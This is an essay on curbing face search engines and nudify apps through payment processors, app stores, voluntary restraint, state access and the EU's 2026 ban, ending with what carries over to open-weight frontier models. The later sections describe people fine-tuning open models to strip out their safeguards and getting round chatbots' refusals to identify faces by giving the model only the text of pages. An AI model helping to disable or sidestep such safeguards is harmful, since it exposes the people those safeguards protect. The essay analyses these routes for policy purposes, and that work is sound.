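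Cutting off cards could also make the remaining users harder to identify. A card payment leaves records with the seller and two banks, which police could use to find out who searched for a victim. Having to buy cryptocurrency first puts off casual users, but a stalker may prefer it because it is harder to trace.

This lever would barely touch Clearview AI, whose government customers presumably pay under contract and could send money directly to its bank.

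### Civitai, HelloSpy and the sites that make fake nudes

Civitai, a website where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them, lost its card processor in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai would pause card payments from 23 May. After that, users could not buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images, or start new memberships.

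The refusal stopped new card income at once, but Civitai stayed online. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) still lists it among the sites that host image models. The paper also reports that Civitai banned models of real people in April 2025, a month before card payments stopped. Losing the processor therefore can't have caused the ban, although payment companies may have been pressing Civitai before then.

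The ban also led users to copy more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. A payment company could push Civitai to remove the models, but it had no way to recall the copies.

HelloSpy, an app for secretly monitoring someone else's phone, cost about €28 a month. Its advertising targeted people who suspected a partner of cheating, and its website showed a woman with a bruised face. PayPal blocked the seller's account after the news site Motherboard reported on the app. In *Paypal back to handling payments for an app that violent partners use*, Köver found that the seller had returned under a new company name. PayPal blocked the new account a few hours after she asked about it, but a few days later he was back under yet another name.

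The disguise should not have fooled PayPal. The app's website had not changed, and customers saw the name HelloSpy while they paid. PayPal evidently checked the company behind the account but not what it sold. The same man sold five other spying apps that still took payment through PayPal, and about a dozen other makers of such apps used it too. The software manufacturer in the spam study had the same problem and kept buying its own products to find each new account, but PayPal acted on HelloSpy when journalists called.

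Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, of Brown University, compiled more than a hundred documents, including research papers, news reports and laws, and identified 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread or sell fake nude images. Payment processors are one kind, along with app stores, search engines, developer platforms and "critical service providers", which supply things like web hosting and sign-in.

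Websites that make fake nudes depend on several large companies at once. Ding and colleagues cite a count of 85 such sites, in which Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google handled sign-in for 53. Mr.DeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data. No known payment refusal has had as complete a result, though it is not publicly known which provider acted or why.

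Payment companies are under political pressure too. In 2025, 47 American attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay to find and remove sellers of fake nudes. But hardly any laws require them to. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on such images and found that only five were aimed at technology companies, and those covered websites and image-making tools, not payment companies.

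The Brown study relied on documents, so it can show who supplies whom but not whether fewer people made fake nudes after a supplier refused service. Its researchers did not place orders or follow sellers from one processor to another. The study also included only kinds of technology with several independent sources, so it may have missed suppliers that journalists have not written about. Ding and colleagues themselves recommend research on the "ripple effects" of each measure. The spam studies did that kind of research for medicines and software, but there is no equivalent for fake nudes or face search.

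### Private refusals and lawful sellers

Critics object that payment companies punish sellers without a hearing. A bank can close an account and keep the held-back money for months without a judge first deciding whether the seller broke the law. Outsiders can't check the decision. When Köver asked about HelloSpy, PayPal cited banking secrecy in Luxembourg, where it is licensed. That secrecy protected a seller who should have been blocked, but it would also hide an unfair refusal.

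Payment companies have also cut off organisations that no court had ruled against. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local payment company to start processing the donations again.

Lawful sellers can be harmed even when nobody is targeting them. Visa's 2011 rules classed every online pharmacy as high-risk, licensed or not, and McCoy and colleagues found that new accounts for online pharmacies had become extremely hard to get. A bank also has little reason to look closely at a doubtful case, because closing the account is cheaper than checking the complaint. A shop that takes €5,000 a month at a 2% fee earns the bank €100 a month, which an hour or two of staff time would use up.

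One reply is that nobody has a right to a card account, and banks can choose their customers because they bear the losses when a seller cheats. This argument is reasonable where a seller has many banks to choose from. It is much weaker when Visa and Mastercard both refuse a seller, because that comes close to banning the seller from selling online to ordinary customers.

A better reply is for payment companies to refuse service only after a court or regulator has heard the seller and publicly ruled its service unlawful. A bank that closes the account is then only acting on that ruling. The bank could also give the seller notice, reasons and a chance to appeal, and return any money it had earned lawfully. For PimEyes, a regulator would first have to issue the formal decision that the Hamburg authority avoided.

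Strict conditions also make evasion easier. Complaints about software had to come from the brand's owner and be backed by a test purchase. This protected honest shops, but two programmes escaped by dropping one brand.

Face search also has lawful customers, such as people looking for stolen pictures of themselves, and closing PimEyes's account would cut them off along with the stalkers. A processor could instead set conditions for keeping the account open, as Apple did with Grok. For example, it could require PimEyes to check that customers are searching for their own face. That would be a much bigger change for PimEyes than switching banks, and the company might prefer to look for a processor that required less.

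## Restricted access: companies that held back and states that buy

PimEyes tells its customers to search only for their own faces, but doesn't check whether they do. This rule is a form of restricted access, in which a capability exists but only some people may use it.

A company can restrict access voluntarily by not offering face search or by offering it only to certain customers, and it can reverse that choice at any time. It can also set conditions in its contracts on how customers use the service, but these depend on the company checking what customers do and cutting off those who break them. A law or court order can also limit who may search, and the company can't lift that limit on its own. Clearview AI's promise to leave the private market was voluntary until its 2022 settlement made it enforceable.

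### What Google and Facebook kept back

Google could have offered face search years before PimEyes existed. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, who had just stepped down as Google's chief executive, said face search was the one technology the company had built and then decided to withhold. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, recalls the remark in an interview with Allyn in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*. As an example of the danger, Schmidt described a dictator using the technology.

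In 2017 Facebook engineer Tommer Leyvand showed colleagues a working prototype, a phone strapped to the brim of a baseball cap that could name the people he looked at. *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2023) quotes Hill's account of its possible uses, such as reminding someone at a party to ask about an acquaintance's children. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in 2021 that naming people at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*. By 2023 Meta had still not released the technology, and Leyvand had left for Apple.

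It's hard to say how much of this restraint came from conscience. Facebook fought the Illinois lawsuit over photo tagging from 2015 until 2021. In a $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019, it also agreed to get users' express consent before scanning their faces, according to Gizmodo's *Concerns Over Meta's Smart Glasses Have Reached the U.S. Senate* (2026). That consent would be hard to get for a tool that identifies strangers.

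### Why restraint bought time and little more

Google and Facebook held back face search, but the public got it anyway, with FindFace in 2016 and PimEyes in 2017. Other people could build the same product because Google itself had published the FaceNet training method in 2015 and the photographs were on the open web.

The outcome also depended on the least cautious company. Suppose ten companies could each build a face search engine, and each has a 90% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 20 companies it is about 12%. Real companies watch one another, so the true figures would differ, but it takes only one company to build the search engine, and that company is most likely to be one with little to lose. PimEyes began as two programmers' hobby, so it had less to lose than Google, which had to consider its reputation,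 its advertisers and regulators on several continents.

The length of the delay is uncertain. FindFace appeared five years after Schmidt's remark, but the commercial software that Acquisti and colleagues used in 2011 was still weak, so a small company might not have been able to offer a good public service much earlier, whatever Google did.

Companies' restraint did keep face search small. PimEyes reported about 118,000 searches a day in 2023. If Google had offered face search on its own search page, and one in a thousand of a billion users had used it once a day, that would have been a million searches a day, free and with no subscription form to deter people who were only curious. Google's image search already covered more than ten billion pictures in 2010, according to Lewandowski, about three times what PimEyes claimed fifteen years later.

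Allyn reports that most Silicon Valley watchers expected the large companies to release face search eventually. He compares it to chatbots, which the companies kept in their laboratories until OpenAI released ChatGPT. The large Russian search company Yandex does offer something close, a free image search that the investigative group Bellingcat recommended in 2019 for finding other pictures of the same face. But Google and Meta have not followed in the nine years since PimEyes opened, so competition has had much less effect than it did with chatbots. This is probably because PimEyes doesn't threaten Google's main business as ChatGPT did.

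### Meta's glasses

Of the companies that held back, Meta has come closest to reversing its decision. In February 2026 the New York Times reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses. According to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*, one memo proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other things.

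Three Democratic senators objected to the plan in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026). They accepted that the feature might help blind people but demanded to know how Meta would run it. In April, 75 organisations called it "a red line society must not cross" in a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026). According to that letter, Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica had reportedly sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses. Meta answered, in a statement quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, that its competitors offered this kind of face recognition and it did not. It promised to be thoughtful if it ever released such a feature.

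By then much of the system was already on customers' phones. On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had been adding it since January to the app that controls the glasses, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. The feature, called NameTag inside the company, was switched off. Once activated, it would have worked as follows:

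1. One model finds a face in the camera's picture, a second crops it, and a third turns it into an embedding.
2. The app compares the embedding with others stored on the phone.
3. If one matches, the wearer gets an alert.
4. If none matches, the app saves the cropped face and its embedding in a folder marked "pending".

According to Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*, a researcher added a face to the database by hand to confirm that the matching worked. The app then showed a "Person recognized" alert when that face appeared again.

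Nobody outside Meta knows whose faces the stored gallery would have contained, and this matters more than the software. A version of the app from May invited users to "remember the people you met". If the gallery had held only people the wearer had met, NameTag would have been a memory aid. The New York Times reported that Meta was also considering a version that could recognise strangers with public accounts on its services, which would have been a face search engine that drew on Instagram.

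Bosworth called WIRED's reporting "absolutely dishonest", and a spokesman said that the feature did not exist. The company removed nearly all of the code the next day, according to WIRED's examination of the new version. The digital rights group EFF, which had checked the original findings, claimed victory but warned that Meta had previously stopped using face recognition only when it faced legal and financial consequences.

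This is good evidence that publicity can hold a large company to its word, but the outcome also depended on how Meta happened to build the feature. Researchers could find NameTag because it was meant to run on the phone. If Meta had done the matching on its own servers, the app would have contained little more than a command to upload a picture, which it needs for other features anyway.

NameTag had not returned by early September. Meta's rules for testing prototypes now exclude face recognition, but the company has not ruled out launching it, and Bosworth was still explaining in July how it might work. Later that month Meta announced glasses without a camera, which it sells alongside the models with cameras. *Meta unveils camera-free smart glasses as privacy pressure builds* (Holloway, 2026) presents the new glasses as a response to privacy concerns.

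Meta's restraint covers only its own software. The Harvard students who built I-XRAY used Meta's glasses but got the names through PimEyes, as 404 Media's *The Smart Glasses That Dox Strangers* recounts.

### Chatbots that refuse to name a face

AI chatbots that can read pictures have a similar restriction. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse requests to identify a person from a photo, and that it did so more than 98% of the time. Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models in 2024 told them to act as if "completely face blind", though they could still use other clues, such as a name written in the picture. OpenAI also restricts its customers by contract. Its usage policies of October 2025 forbid them to build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

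These refusals protect celebrities more than anyone else, because a chatbot has no gallery of faces to search and can only name faces that it saw often during training, with names nearby. A few holiday photos of a private person are unlikely to have had much effect on the model. The refusals also don't cover the later steps of a search. I-XRAY used a language model to read the pages that the face search engine had found and to pick out the person's name and occupation. A chatbot that refuses to recognise a face may still do this, because the task involves only text.

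### PimEyes's rules for its own customers

PimEyes has also restricted access, though it began by letting anyone search for anyone. In July 2022 the news site The Intercept reported that the service returned pictures of children, including some that PimEyes itself had labelled potentially explicit. The company did not block searches for children's faces until October 2023, after a New York Times article about children's photos and AI. It enforces the block with software that estimates the age of the person in the uploaded photo.

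The New York Times tested PimEyes's block on searches for children with an old picture of Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen, twins who were television stars as toddlers. PimEyes refused to search for the twin who faced the camera, but it accepted her sister, who was in profile, and returned dozens of other childhood photos of her. Gobronidze, the director of PimEyes, said the software worked well for children under 14 but had trouble with teenagers.

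A simple model shows why teenagers are hard to screen by estimated age. Suppose the software's age estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of three years, and PimEyes blocks anyone who looks under 18. A ten-year-old would get through less than 1% of the time and a 16-year-old about 25% of the time. If PimEyes raised the limit to 21, only about 5% of 16-year-olds would get through, but it would wrongly refuse three-quarters of 19-year-olds, who are paying customers.

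The block also applies only to the uploaded photo, not to the gallery, so a child's pictures can stay there and become searchable when the child grows up. Even so, this is the clearest case of a face search engine cutting back what it sells without being ordered to, and it probably prevents most casual searches for young children on that site.

The rule that adults may search only for themselves is much weaker. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator's claims of enabling ICE doxing* reports figures that Gobronidze published for 1 January to 1 November 2025. In those ten months PimEyes blocked 6,998 accounts, stopped 7,414 searches as they happened and acted on 12 cases that outsiders reported. If customers were still making 118,000 searches a day, it stopped about one search in 5,000.

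PimEyes can't know whether nearly all its customers search for their own faces, because it doesn't ask who they are. Gobronidze told Biometric Update that the system was not designed to establish the identity of either the searcher or the person in the photo. It looks for signs such as automated use, which a stalker searching for one ex-partner would not produce. If PimEyes checked searchers' identities as it checks those of people who opt out, it could enforce its own rule that customers search only for themselves, but it would lose every customer who came to look for somebody else.

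### The state as customer

Clearview restricts access by selling to government agencies, and its buyers include United States federal agencies and local police forces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) placed a $3.75 million order in September 2025, with the stated purposes of investigating child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers. In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection agreed to pay $225,000 for a year's access, which extended the tool to intelligence staff at Border Patrol headquarters.

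Some uses of Clearview have wide support. Investigators used it to identify rioters after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Ukraine has used it to identify dead Russian soldiers so that their families could have the bodies. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, raised both examples in the Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) and said they complicated the story.

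Identifying people at lawful protests is harder to defend. Markey and his colleagues wrote in their letter to Meta that federal agencies had used face recognition for this, according to Computer Weekly. No federal statute sets general limits on police face searches, so the agencies need no new law to do it. A few states have set their own limits, including Montana, which has required a warrant for most such searches since 2023.

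Selling only to states therefore restricts who can buy a search but puts few limits on whom they may search for. It also leaves a private company in control of the gallery. Clearview chooses which governments to serve, and a British tribunal has found that serving foreign police does not by itself put the company outside data protection law.

### The German plan to search the web by face

Germany's government wants this power for its own authorities. Its argument became easier to make after the case of Daniela Klette, a former member of the left-wing militant group Red Army Faction. She had been in hiding for about 30 years when a journalist found recent pictures of her with PimEyes in 2023. Police arrested her in Berlin the following February and said a tip from the public had led them there. Many people thought it absurd that a journalist could run a search that the police could not.

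The cabinet's proposal of April 2026 would let the federal police and the migration office run such searches. The AI Act bans untargeted scraping, so the plan depends on whether the searches can be done without a database. Lewandowski had concluded seven months earlier that they can't. He examined a live search of the whole web and three narrower methods.

- **Searching only selected websites.** This is quicker than searching the whole web, but the person may not be on them, and the social networks that matter most are enormous. Instagram's members were uploading 95 million pictures and videos a day in 2016. At 1.5 seconds of processing for each, the limit in NIST's video test, a single day's uploads would keep about 1,650 processor cores busy for a day.
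- **Using the access that platforms give to other programs.** Few platforms offer it, and they limit what outsiders can request.
- **Sending the photo to an ordinary image search engine and checking the results.** Such engines compare things like colours and outlines. When Lewandowski uploaded a black-and-white portrait to Google and Bing, they returned other black-and-white portraits, none of them of the same person.

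He also rejects the idea that police could keep the pictures only briefly. By his definition, any systematic storage of records creates a database, however few the records and however soon they are deleted.

A court might use a narrower definition, and this is the opinion's weakest legal point. Searching selected websites is also more workable than the general conclusion suggests. A hundred processor cores could check a million pictures from chosen websites in a little over four hours, plus download time. This might help investigators find a fugitive with a known hobby, and because the search is aimed at one person, it would probably not count as untargeted scraping. But the government seems to want to put a name to any face, which this method would not do.

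Police could also send the photo to PimEyes or Clearview, an option Lewandowski deliberately left out because his question was whether police could manage without a biometric database. They would then rely on a gallery that nobody could lawfully build in the EU today, and help fund its growth.

### The masked officers

In 2025 the debate over who should be able to search faces shifted to members of the public identifying government officers. ICE officers had begun wearing masks during arrests, and a group led by Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, set out to name them. According to press reports, the group used generative AI to fill in the covered part of the face, then searched for the completed image with PimEyes. Skinner said the method worked if at least 35% of the face was visible. By late August the group had identified at least 20 officers.

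Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, argued in a letter to PimEyes on 17 September that a name is enough to find an officer's home and family, and that gangs could also use PimEyes (Blackburn, 2025). She cited a nearly 700% increase in assaults on ICE agents, but did not give the number of assaults or link any of them to a face search. Her strongest points were unrelated to ICE. She asked why PimEyes demands identity documents from people who want to opt out but not from people who search, and pointed out that its alert feature could tell a stalker whenever a new picture of the victim appeared.

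Gobronidze sent an eight-page reply on 23 September. He again denied that PimEyes uses biometric recognition and wrote that it only returns links to pages that are already public. He wrote that the main danger to officers came from the personal details that others publish about them. Blackburn answered on 31 October that his distinction between comparing photographs and comparing faces was a matter of wording. She accused PimEyes of concentrating and linking scattered information.

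She was right about that. A stranger can use an officer's wedding photo on a cousin's website to identify the officer only if a search with a picture taken at an arrest finds it. Gobronidze also told her on 3 November that European and British regulators had examined PimEyes and found no violations. Four days later the Hamburg authority closed its case, saying it considered the service unlawful.

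But Biometric Update could not find an independently verified example of PimEyes identifying a federal officer in the way Blackburn described. Gobronidze denies that PimEyes unmasks anyone, but that doesn't settle the matter, because Skinner's group could use other software to unmask a face before searching for it.

The method is risky for people who have never worked for ICE. Software that fills in a hidden jaw has to guess its shape, so the search runs on a partly artificial face. With a gallery of 3.5 billion faces and a false-match rate of 1 in 10 billion, a search with a good photo returns 0.35 false matches on average. If reconstruction made false matches a hundred times more common, there would be 35. The activists would then have to choose among the candidates by hand, and a mistake would put a stranger's name on a public list.

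Blackburn asked whether PimEyes could block searches for federal officers. Gobronidze said that automatic blocking would be unreliable and could censor journalism, and offered to remove links temporarily when the police made a verified request. He did not mention that PimEyes would need the officers' faces to recognise them, so a company in Dubai would hold the most complete list of masked American agents outside the government.

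Her own remedy is a bill that would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Federal law already forbids publishing officers' home addresses in order to threaten them. Noah Chauvin, a law professor who used to advise the Department of Homeland Security, thinks the bill violates the First Amendment because it would punish people for publishing lawfully obtained information of public interest.

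### Should only states be able to search?

In her letter, Blackburn accepted that face search can help find dangerous offenders "in the carefully trained hands of law enforcement" but objected to public access, a view many people share. Unlike PimEyes subscribers, police officers have supervisors, can lose their jobs for misusing a search, and may need the resulting evidence to stand up in court. Most people are also far more likely to be harmed by an obsessive acquaintance than by a federal agency.

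The trouble with this view is that a rule reserving face search for governments would give it to dictators, the people Schmidt worried about. Even in democracies, safeguards are often weak. Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested, had no say in whether the police checked the match properly, and someone identified at a protest may never learn of it.

Defenders of public access argue that citizens need the same tool to watch the state, and the masked officers are their best example. Someone injured by an unidentified officer can't easily sue or complain. ICE buys Clearview searches partly to identify people who assault its officers, so without PimEyes only the state could identify people by their faces.

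Public access still leaves the state with more power than activists. British and Australian police have used PimEyes too, and the state also has its own tools, address registers and the power to arrest the person it finds, while an activist can only publish a name. The service that exposes 20 officers is also open to stalkers, because it doesn't require users to have a public purpose.

Visible badge numbers are probably a better way to identify masked officers than face searches. A badge number lets an injured person complain without revealing to a gang or a stalker where the officer lives. In September 2025, California passed laws that restricted masks and required officers to show a name or badge number, and the federal government sued to block them.

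## What carries over to open-weight frontier models

In 2015 Google published its method for training a face model but did not release the trained model, so other programmers had to train their own. Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, known as weights, so others can use the models without training them. Some of these models are nearly as capable as frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks.

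A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, repair the safeguards or switch the model off. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can do none of this with downloaded copies. Whoever has a copy can retrain it, strip out its safeguards, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on without the developer knowing.

Face models have been in this position for about a decade, yet lawsuits and regulators have still changed who can use them. That suggests an argument for optimism about open weights:

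1. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
2. A model does harm only together with complements, such as a gallery, a sales channel or a physical material.
3. Most people get those complements through a few chokepoints.
4. Governments, courts or bad publicity can make the companies that run the chokepoints act.
5. Society can therefore limit the harm after release.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because limiting a harm could mean halving it, and the argument does not establish whether that would be enough.

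### The argument applied to four harms

| Claim | Face search | Fake nude images | Cyberattack | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the model | True | True | True of published models | True of published models |
| Harm needs something besides the model | Yes, a gallery of faces | Barely, since one photo of the victim is enough | Partly, since most attacks need a target with an unrepaired weakness | Yes, materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
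| That complement passes through a chokepoint | Sales do, but existing galleries don't | Only for people who use an app or website | Partly, through software makers and hosting companies | Largely, through specialist suppliers |
| The companies there can be made to act | Sometimes | Often, but the sellers come back | Software makers usually want to, but their customers are slow | Probably, though not in every country |

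The argument comes from face search but fits it less neatly than one might expect. Having to build a gallery of face images is an obstacle for newcomers, but PimEyes and Clearview built theirs years ago. Banks and app stores can make it harder for these companies to sell searches, but they can't take the galleries away.

Unlike face identification, making a fake nude doesn't require a gallery. Besides the model, the offender needs a picture of the victim, and usually already has one from the victim's social media profile. App stores and payment companies matter here only because most offenders don't run models themselves. Anyone who can install an image model on a home computer avoids the stores, the card networks and the hosting companies.

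In a cyberattack, the complement is often a flaw in somebody else's software. The maker can release a fix that protects every customer who installs it, and rarely needs a regulator's threat to do so. Defenders can also use the same open model to look for flaws before attackers find them. But many organisations install fixes late or never, and some common attacks, such as a convincing email that asks for a password, need no software flaw.

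Biological misuse fits the argument best. A language model can give advice, but it can't supply materials, equipment or laboratory skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and the contents of each order. Many do so voluntarily, and governments could require all of them to. A rule in one country doesn't bind a supplier in another, as Clearview's unpaid fines illustrate. But rules are easier to enforce against a supplier with laboratories and a reputation than against a 12-person search company that keeps changing its address.

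So the argument is strongest for the harm in which a single failure would cost the most.

### What the weights already contain

The main reason to doubt the analogy is that a face model can do very little without a gallery, whereas most of what a frontier model can do is in its weights. A frontier model can answer questions and write programs on a computer with no internet connection. A regulator therefore can't limit such a model by ordering a separate collection deleted or by blocking the crawler that keeps the collection up to date.

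This weakens the claim that a model can do harm only in combination with other resources. The effect is larger for fake images and deceptive emails, where the model's output is itself the harmful object, than for biological attacks, which need much more than the output.

Safeguards inside the model don't make up for the missing gallery. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company can keep those refusals in place when the model runs on its own server. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, takes far less effort than the original training. Separate filters that a developer publishes with the weights are even easier to remove, because the user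 can choose not to run them.

The developer of an open model, like somebody who posts a cloaked photo, has to choose a protection first, and everyone else can then take years to find a way around it.

Large models need far more computing power than face models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, which takes 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, and the companies that rent it out could ask their customers who they are. But OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, which take up around 60 gigabytes at half a byte each, so it fits on one such chip. A hosting company also can't easily tell harmful work from ordinary work without looking at its customers' data.

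### Agents and the work of building the rest

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a program that runs code, so it can carry out a series of steps by itself. Agents make some complements easier to get. The Harvard students were good programmers, and they needed four days to connect camera glasses to a face search engine. Somebody who can't program could now ask an agent to do much of that work.

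Agents could even make it easier to build the gallery, which has been the biggest barrier to face search. Computing embeddings for 3 billion pictures would cost about €37,500, assuming 1.5 seconds per picture, the time NIST's video test allows, and three cents per hour on one processor core. An agent can't reduce that bill by much, but it can write the crawler, fix it when websites change and build the index, which would otherwise take skilled people months. One person who isn't a programmer could then complete a hobby project that previously took two programmers.

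Agents can do much less about complements that depend on somebody's permission. A new seller still needs a bank to open an account, and a laboratory supplier still has to agree to ship an order. Controls that depend on a company's approval should therefore last longer than those that worked because building things was hard, which will probably weaken.

They will also have more work to do. If AI agents let the makers of the disguised nudify apps release ten times as many a week, ten times as many would be on sale at any time, unless the stores used their own agents to find each app faster.

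### When stopping nine attempts in ten is enough

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to cause some harm, and a measure stops 90% of them. If the harm is a fake nude image, 9,000 people are spared. The other 1,000 are harmed and deserve help, but a city attorney or a campaign group can learn from their cases and go after the next app. Most people would call that measure a success.

Now suppose that each attempt is an effort to start an epidemic, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

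1 − 0.999^n

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is still 63%. To get it below 1%, a measure would have to prevent about 9,990 of the 10,000 attempts. No measure against face search or fake nudes has come close to that.

The lever cuts the expected number of successes by 90% in both cases, which for epidemics means from ten to one. But that one epidemic could kill a great many people before anyone learned how to improve the lever.

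The number of attempts matters as much as the lever, and 10,000 is surely far too high for biological attacks.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success without the lever | Chance with a lever that stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |

If only ten people in the world would ever seriously try, an ordinary lever would do a lot of good, but nobody knows the true number. An open model could also increase that number by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up, or raise each attempt's chance of success. People who disagree about open weights often disagree about how many people would try and how likely each attempt is to succeed, and face search provides no evidence about either.

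The formula also treats all attempts as alike, which overstates the lever's effect. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 people are only curious and 100 are determined, and the lever stops 9,000 of the curious and none of the determined. It has stopped 90% of the people, but if only the determined could succeed, it has not reduced the risk of catastrophe. Face search suggests this is a realistic worry, since app-store removals and payment cut-offs mostly affect casual users.

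Cyberattacks fall between the two. Most cause limited damage to one organisation, which can restore its files and improve its defences, so reducing the number of attacks is worthwhile. But an attack on widely used software can hit thousands of organisations at once, and in that case the number of attempts is a poor measure of the damage.

### The European ban on systems that make fake nudes

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, tries to address a harm that people already cause with open models. The Act already banned the untargeted scraping of faces. The amendment also bans systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

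A provider, meaning a company or person that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The purpose of the system is to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for that purpose. The regulation's preamble adds that developers may still build systems that can technically make such images. It suggests safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. When people get round the safeguards, the provider has to respond, but regulators should take into account how it released the system, including whether the release was open source. A company that runs its model through its own website can block a workaround the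 next day, while the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope people switch.

Köver explains that anyone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, applies the same reasoning to anyone who fine-tunes a permitted image model such as Stable Diffusion to undress people, or who makes an add-on file for that purpose. The AI Act's exemption for much open-source software doesn't cover banned practices.

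It is less clear whether the ban covers people who share bare weights. The Act's ban applies to AI *systems*, and a file of weights arguably becomes part of a system only when somebody builds it into a program. A site that hosts thousands of altered models might therefore escape the ban, even though the person who turns one of them into a nudify app does not.

People may argue even more over the phrase "significant technical modification". Suppose a developer publishes an image model that refuses to undress people, and a stranger publishes an add-on that removes that safeguard. A user who loads both has a working nudifier within minutes. If loading the add-on counts as a significant modification, the stranger is liable rather than the developer. If it doesn't, the developer may have broken the ban by publishing a model whose safeguard was too easy to remove.

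AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned in April, before the EU settled the text, against making providers liable for every conceivable misuse, because nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. Strict liability could also drive out small developers and researchers and leave the field to the largest companies. But a developer that was never liable for easily removed safeguards would have little reason to make better ones. Requiring only "reasonable" safeguards is a sensible compromise, though companies can't plan around it until they know what "reasonable" means. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

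The ban reaches private individuals less than some reports suggest. Alexandersson writes that it covers them, but the AI Act regulates users as "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Sexualisierte Deepfakes*, explains that national criminal law decides such cases. A separate directive requires EU countries to criminalise, by 14 June 2027, creating and publishing certain sexualised fakes where serious harm is likely. Germany wants to go further and punish making them, even if they stay private. A man who used a model on his own computer to undress a colleague in a photo would then face prosecution if the image were discovered.

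### Nine of the ten largest sites

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused it because of its content. Eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Many of the sites ask users to tick a box confirming that they have consent.

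In a press release, the Austrian Greens concluded from the result that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards (Grüne (2026)). That is very likely true, but the test can't prove it, because the pictures showed invented people, so there was no one whose consent a site would need. Researchers who uploaded a real person's photo without consent would commit the abuse they were investigating. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or let testers use real photos that people have donated.

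A first-day count also reflects voluntary compliance more than what enforcement can achieve. Enforcement may be slow to begin. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver, while Austria had not named an authority. The fines may not deter small sites either. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that small companies again face the lower of the AI Act's two limits, so a site with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most 7%, or €70,000.

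At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites also relied on Cloudflare and Google, and one was linked to a platform that advertised on Meta. These companies are the chokepoints through which the sites can be restricted. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta the same day how they prevent the spread of nudify apps.

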